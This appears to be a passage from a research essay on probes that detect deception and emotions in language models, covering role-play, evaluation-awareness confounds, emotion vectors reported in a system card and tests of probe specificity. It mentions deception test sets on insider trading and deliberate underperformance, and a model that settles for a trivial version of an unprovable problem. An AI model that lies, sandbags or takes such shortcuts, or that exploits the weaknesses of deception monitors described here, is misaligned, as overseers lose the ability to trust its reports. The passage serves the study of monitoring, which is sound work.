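Whether a probe should flag false statements made in role-play depends on what the probe is for. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, because a false claim can mislead a user whatever the reason for it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares role-play to acting. An actor says false things without trying to deceive anybody, so a detector of deceptive intent should not flag them. A probe that doesn't flag role-play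 can therefore score well as a detector of intent but poorly as a detector of falsehood on the same answers.

The tests themselves may also confound the results. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) applied a probe meant to detect whether a model is being tested to four sets of deception prompts. The probe classified 100% of the prompts about insider trading as test-like, 94% of those about deliberately underperforming, 81% of those about role-play and 37% of those in the fourth set. If the honest examples come from ordinary conversations, a deception probe could score well by detecting tests instead of deception. The test probe could also be responding to something other than tests.

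### Emotion probes in a system card

Developers also use probes to judge a model's apparent emotional state. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a document about the new model Claude Mythos Preview and its tests, describes how researchers used emotion vectors like those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to help assess the model's possible welfare. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners.

The researchers offered four Claude models pairs of tasks from a set of 3,600 and ranked the tasks by the models' choices. They measured the emotion vectors just before each model began its reply. In all four models, arousal was higher for preferred tasks (r = 0.35 to 0.43). Valence had no consistent relation to preference (r = −0.14 to 0.22). The emotions most strongly associated with preferred tasks included "ecstatic" and "surprised", but also "alarmed" in one model and "enraged" in another.

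Anthropic inferred that the models are more engaged by tasks they prefer, but don't necessarily represent positive emotions. This caution is sensible because the arousal axis doesn't measure whether the engagement is pleasant. Even "engaged" may be too specific, since a request about a frightening situation could raise the arousal reading whether or not the model preferred the task. The preferred tasks included helping a worried owner understand a sick dog's blood tests and advising an employee who had discovered fraud in a drug trial.

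The system card also cites a link between preferences and valence as one reason for slightly more confidence in the model's reports about itself, but the correlation never exceeds 0.22, which is weak support. A separate test compared probe readings with another model's ratings of the emotion in Mythos Preview's answers about its own situation. The correlations ranged from 0.18 for calm to 0.46 for valence, so the readings and ratings are related but far from interchangeable.

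Other readings were more specific. Over 847 attempts in which a software tool returned no output, the "frustrated" vector peaked early, "desperate" rose gradually, and "sorry" rose towards the end as the model drafted an apology. A single arousal score would not have shown this order. But the model also wrote comments such as "This is getting desperate", so the probe may partly have measured emotion already stated in the text.

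In another example, the model tried to prove an inequality that can't be proved. The "desperate" reading rose as attempts failed and fell when the model settled for a trivial version of the problem. Anthropic suggests that representations of negative emotion may cause some bad behaviour. The order of events and the steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5 fit this, but a hard task could also cause both the reading and the shortcut.

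Anthropic sometimes used signs of negative emotion to find badly framed training tasks. The probe doesn't have to be very specific for this, because a researcher can inspect the task and see what is wrong. Anthropic is much more careful about drawing conclusions about welfare. It notes that the vectors have the same limits as those from Sonnet 4.5, and it does not treat the readings as evidence for or against experience.

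### How to show that a probe is specific

A probe for deception should separate lies from honest statements that are equally tense, surprising and disobedient. In the ten-channel example, the plain average separated fear from calm but not from anger, so testing it only against calm would have made it look like a good fear detector. Researchers should therefore compare lies with true answers given under the same pressure, and real emergencies with heated arguments about dinner.

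The false positive rate should be measured separately on harmless conversations that are tense. Suppose 2% of harmless conversations are tense, and a probe flags half of these and no other harmless ones. Its overall false positive rate is only 1%. On a helpline where every conversation is tense, the same probe would flag half of the harmless ones.

If researchers already have an arousal axis for the model, they can also check how much of the probe it explains. Let $v$ be the probe's direction and $a$ a vector of length 1 along the arousal axis. Removing the shared part leaves

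$$v_{\perp} = v - (v \cdot a)\,a.$$

A large drop in accuracy when $v_{\perp}$ replaces $v$ would suggest that the probe relied on arousal. A small drop would be less conclusive, because other directions may also correlate with arousal, and the arousal axis is unreliable in several models. So this check can't replace matched examples.

Probes also need to be tested in new settings. Sofroniew and colleagues found with their probe for hidden emotions that holding back some of the same generated dialogues for testing is not enough. The new examples should come from different authors, topics and kinds of deception, and someone who had no part in making the training data should label them. McKenzie and colleagues noticeably improved their probe by adding as few as 32 examples from the setting where they would use it, which suggests that the original weights didn't transfer perfectly.

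Researchers can also add the direction to the model's activations or subtract it. If the direction represents deception, adding it should make the model say more things that it would otherwise reject as false, and subtracting it should do the opposite. Obedience, tone and general accuracy should change much less. The same test should be run with random directions of the same length, and with the arousal axis, which also affects behaviour.

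An intervention can show that adding a direction to a model's activations makes it lie, but not what raises the probe's score in ordinary use. The score could also rise in response to fiction, arguments and difficult homework. To claim that a high score means deception, researchers need evidence from both interventions and ordinary use, and an estimate of how common deception is where the probe will run.
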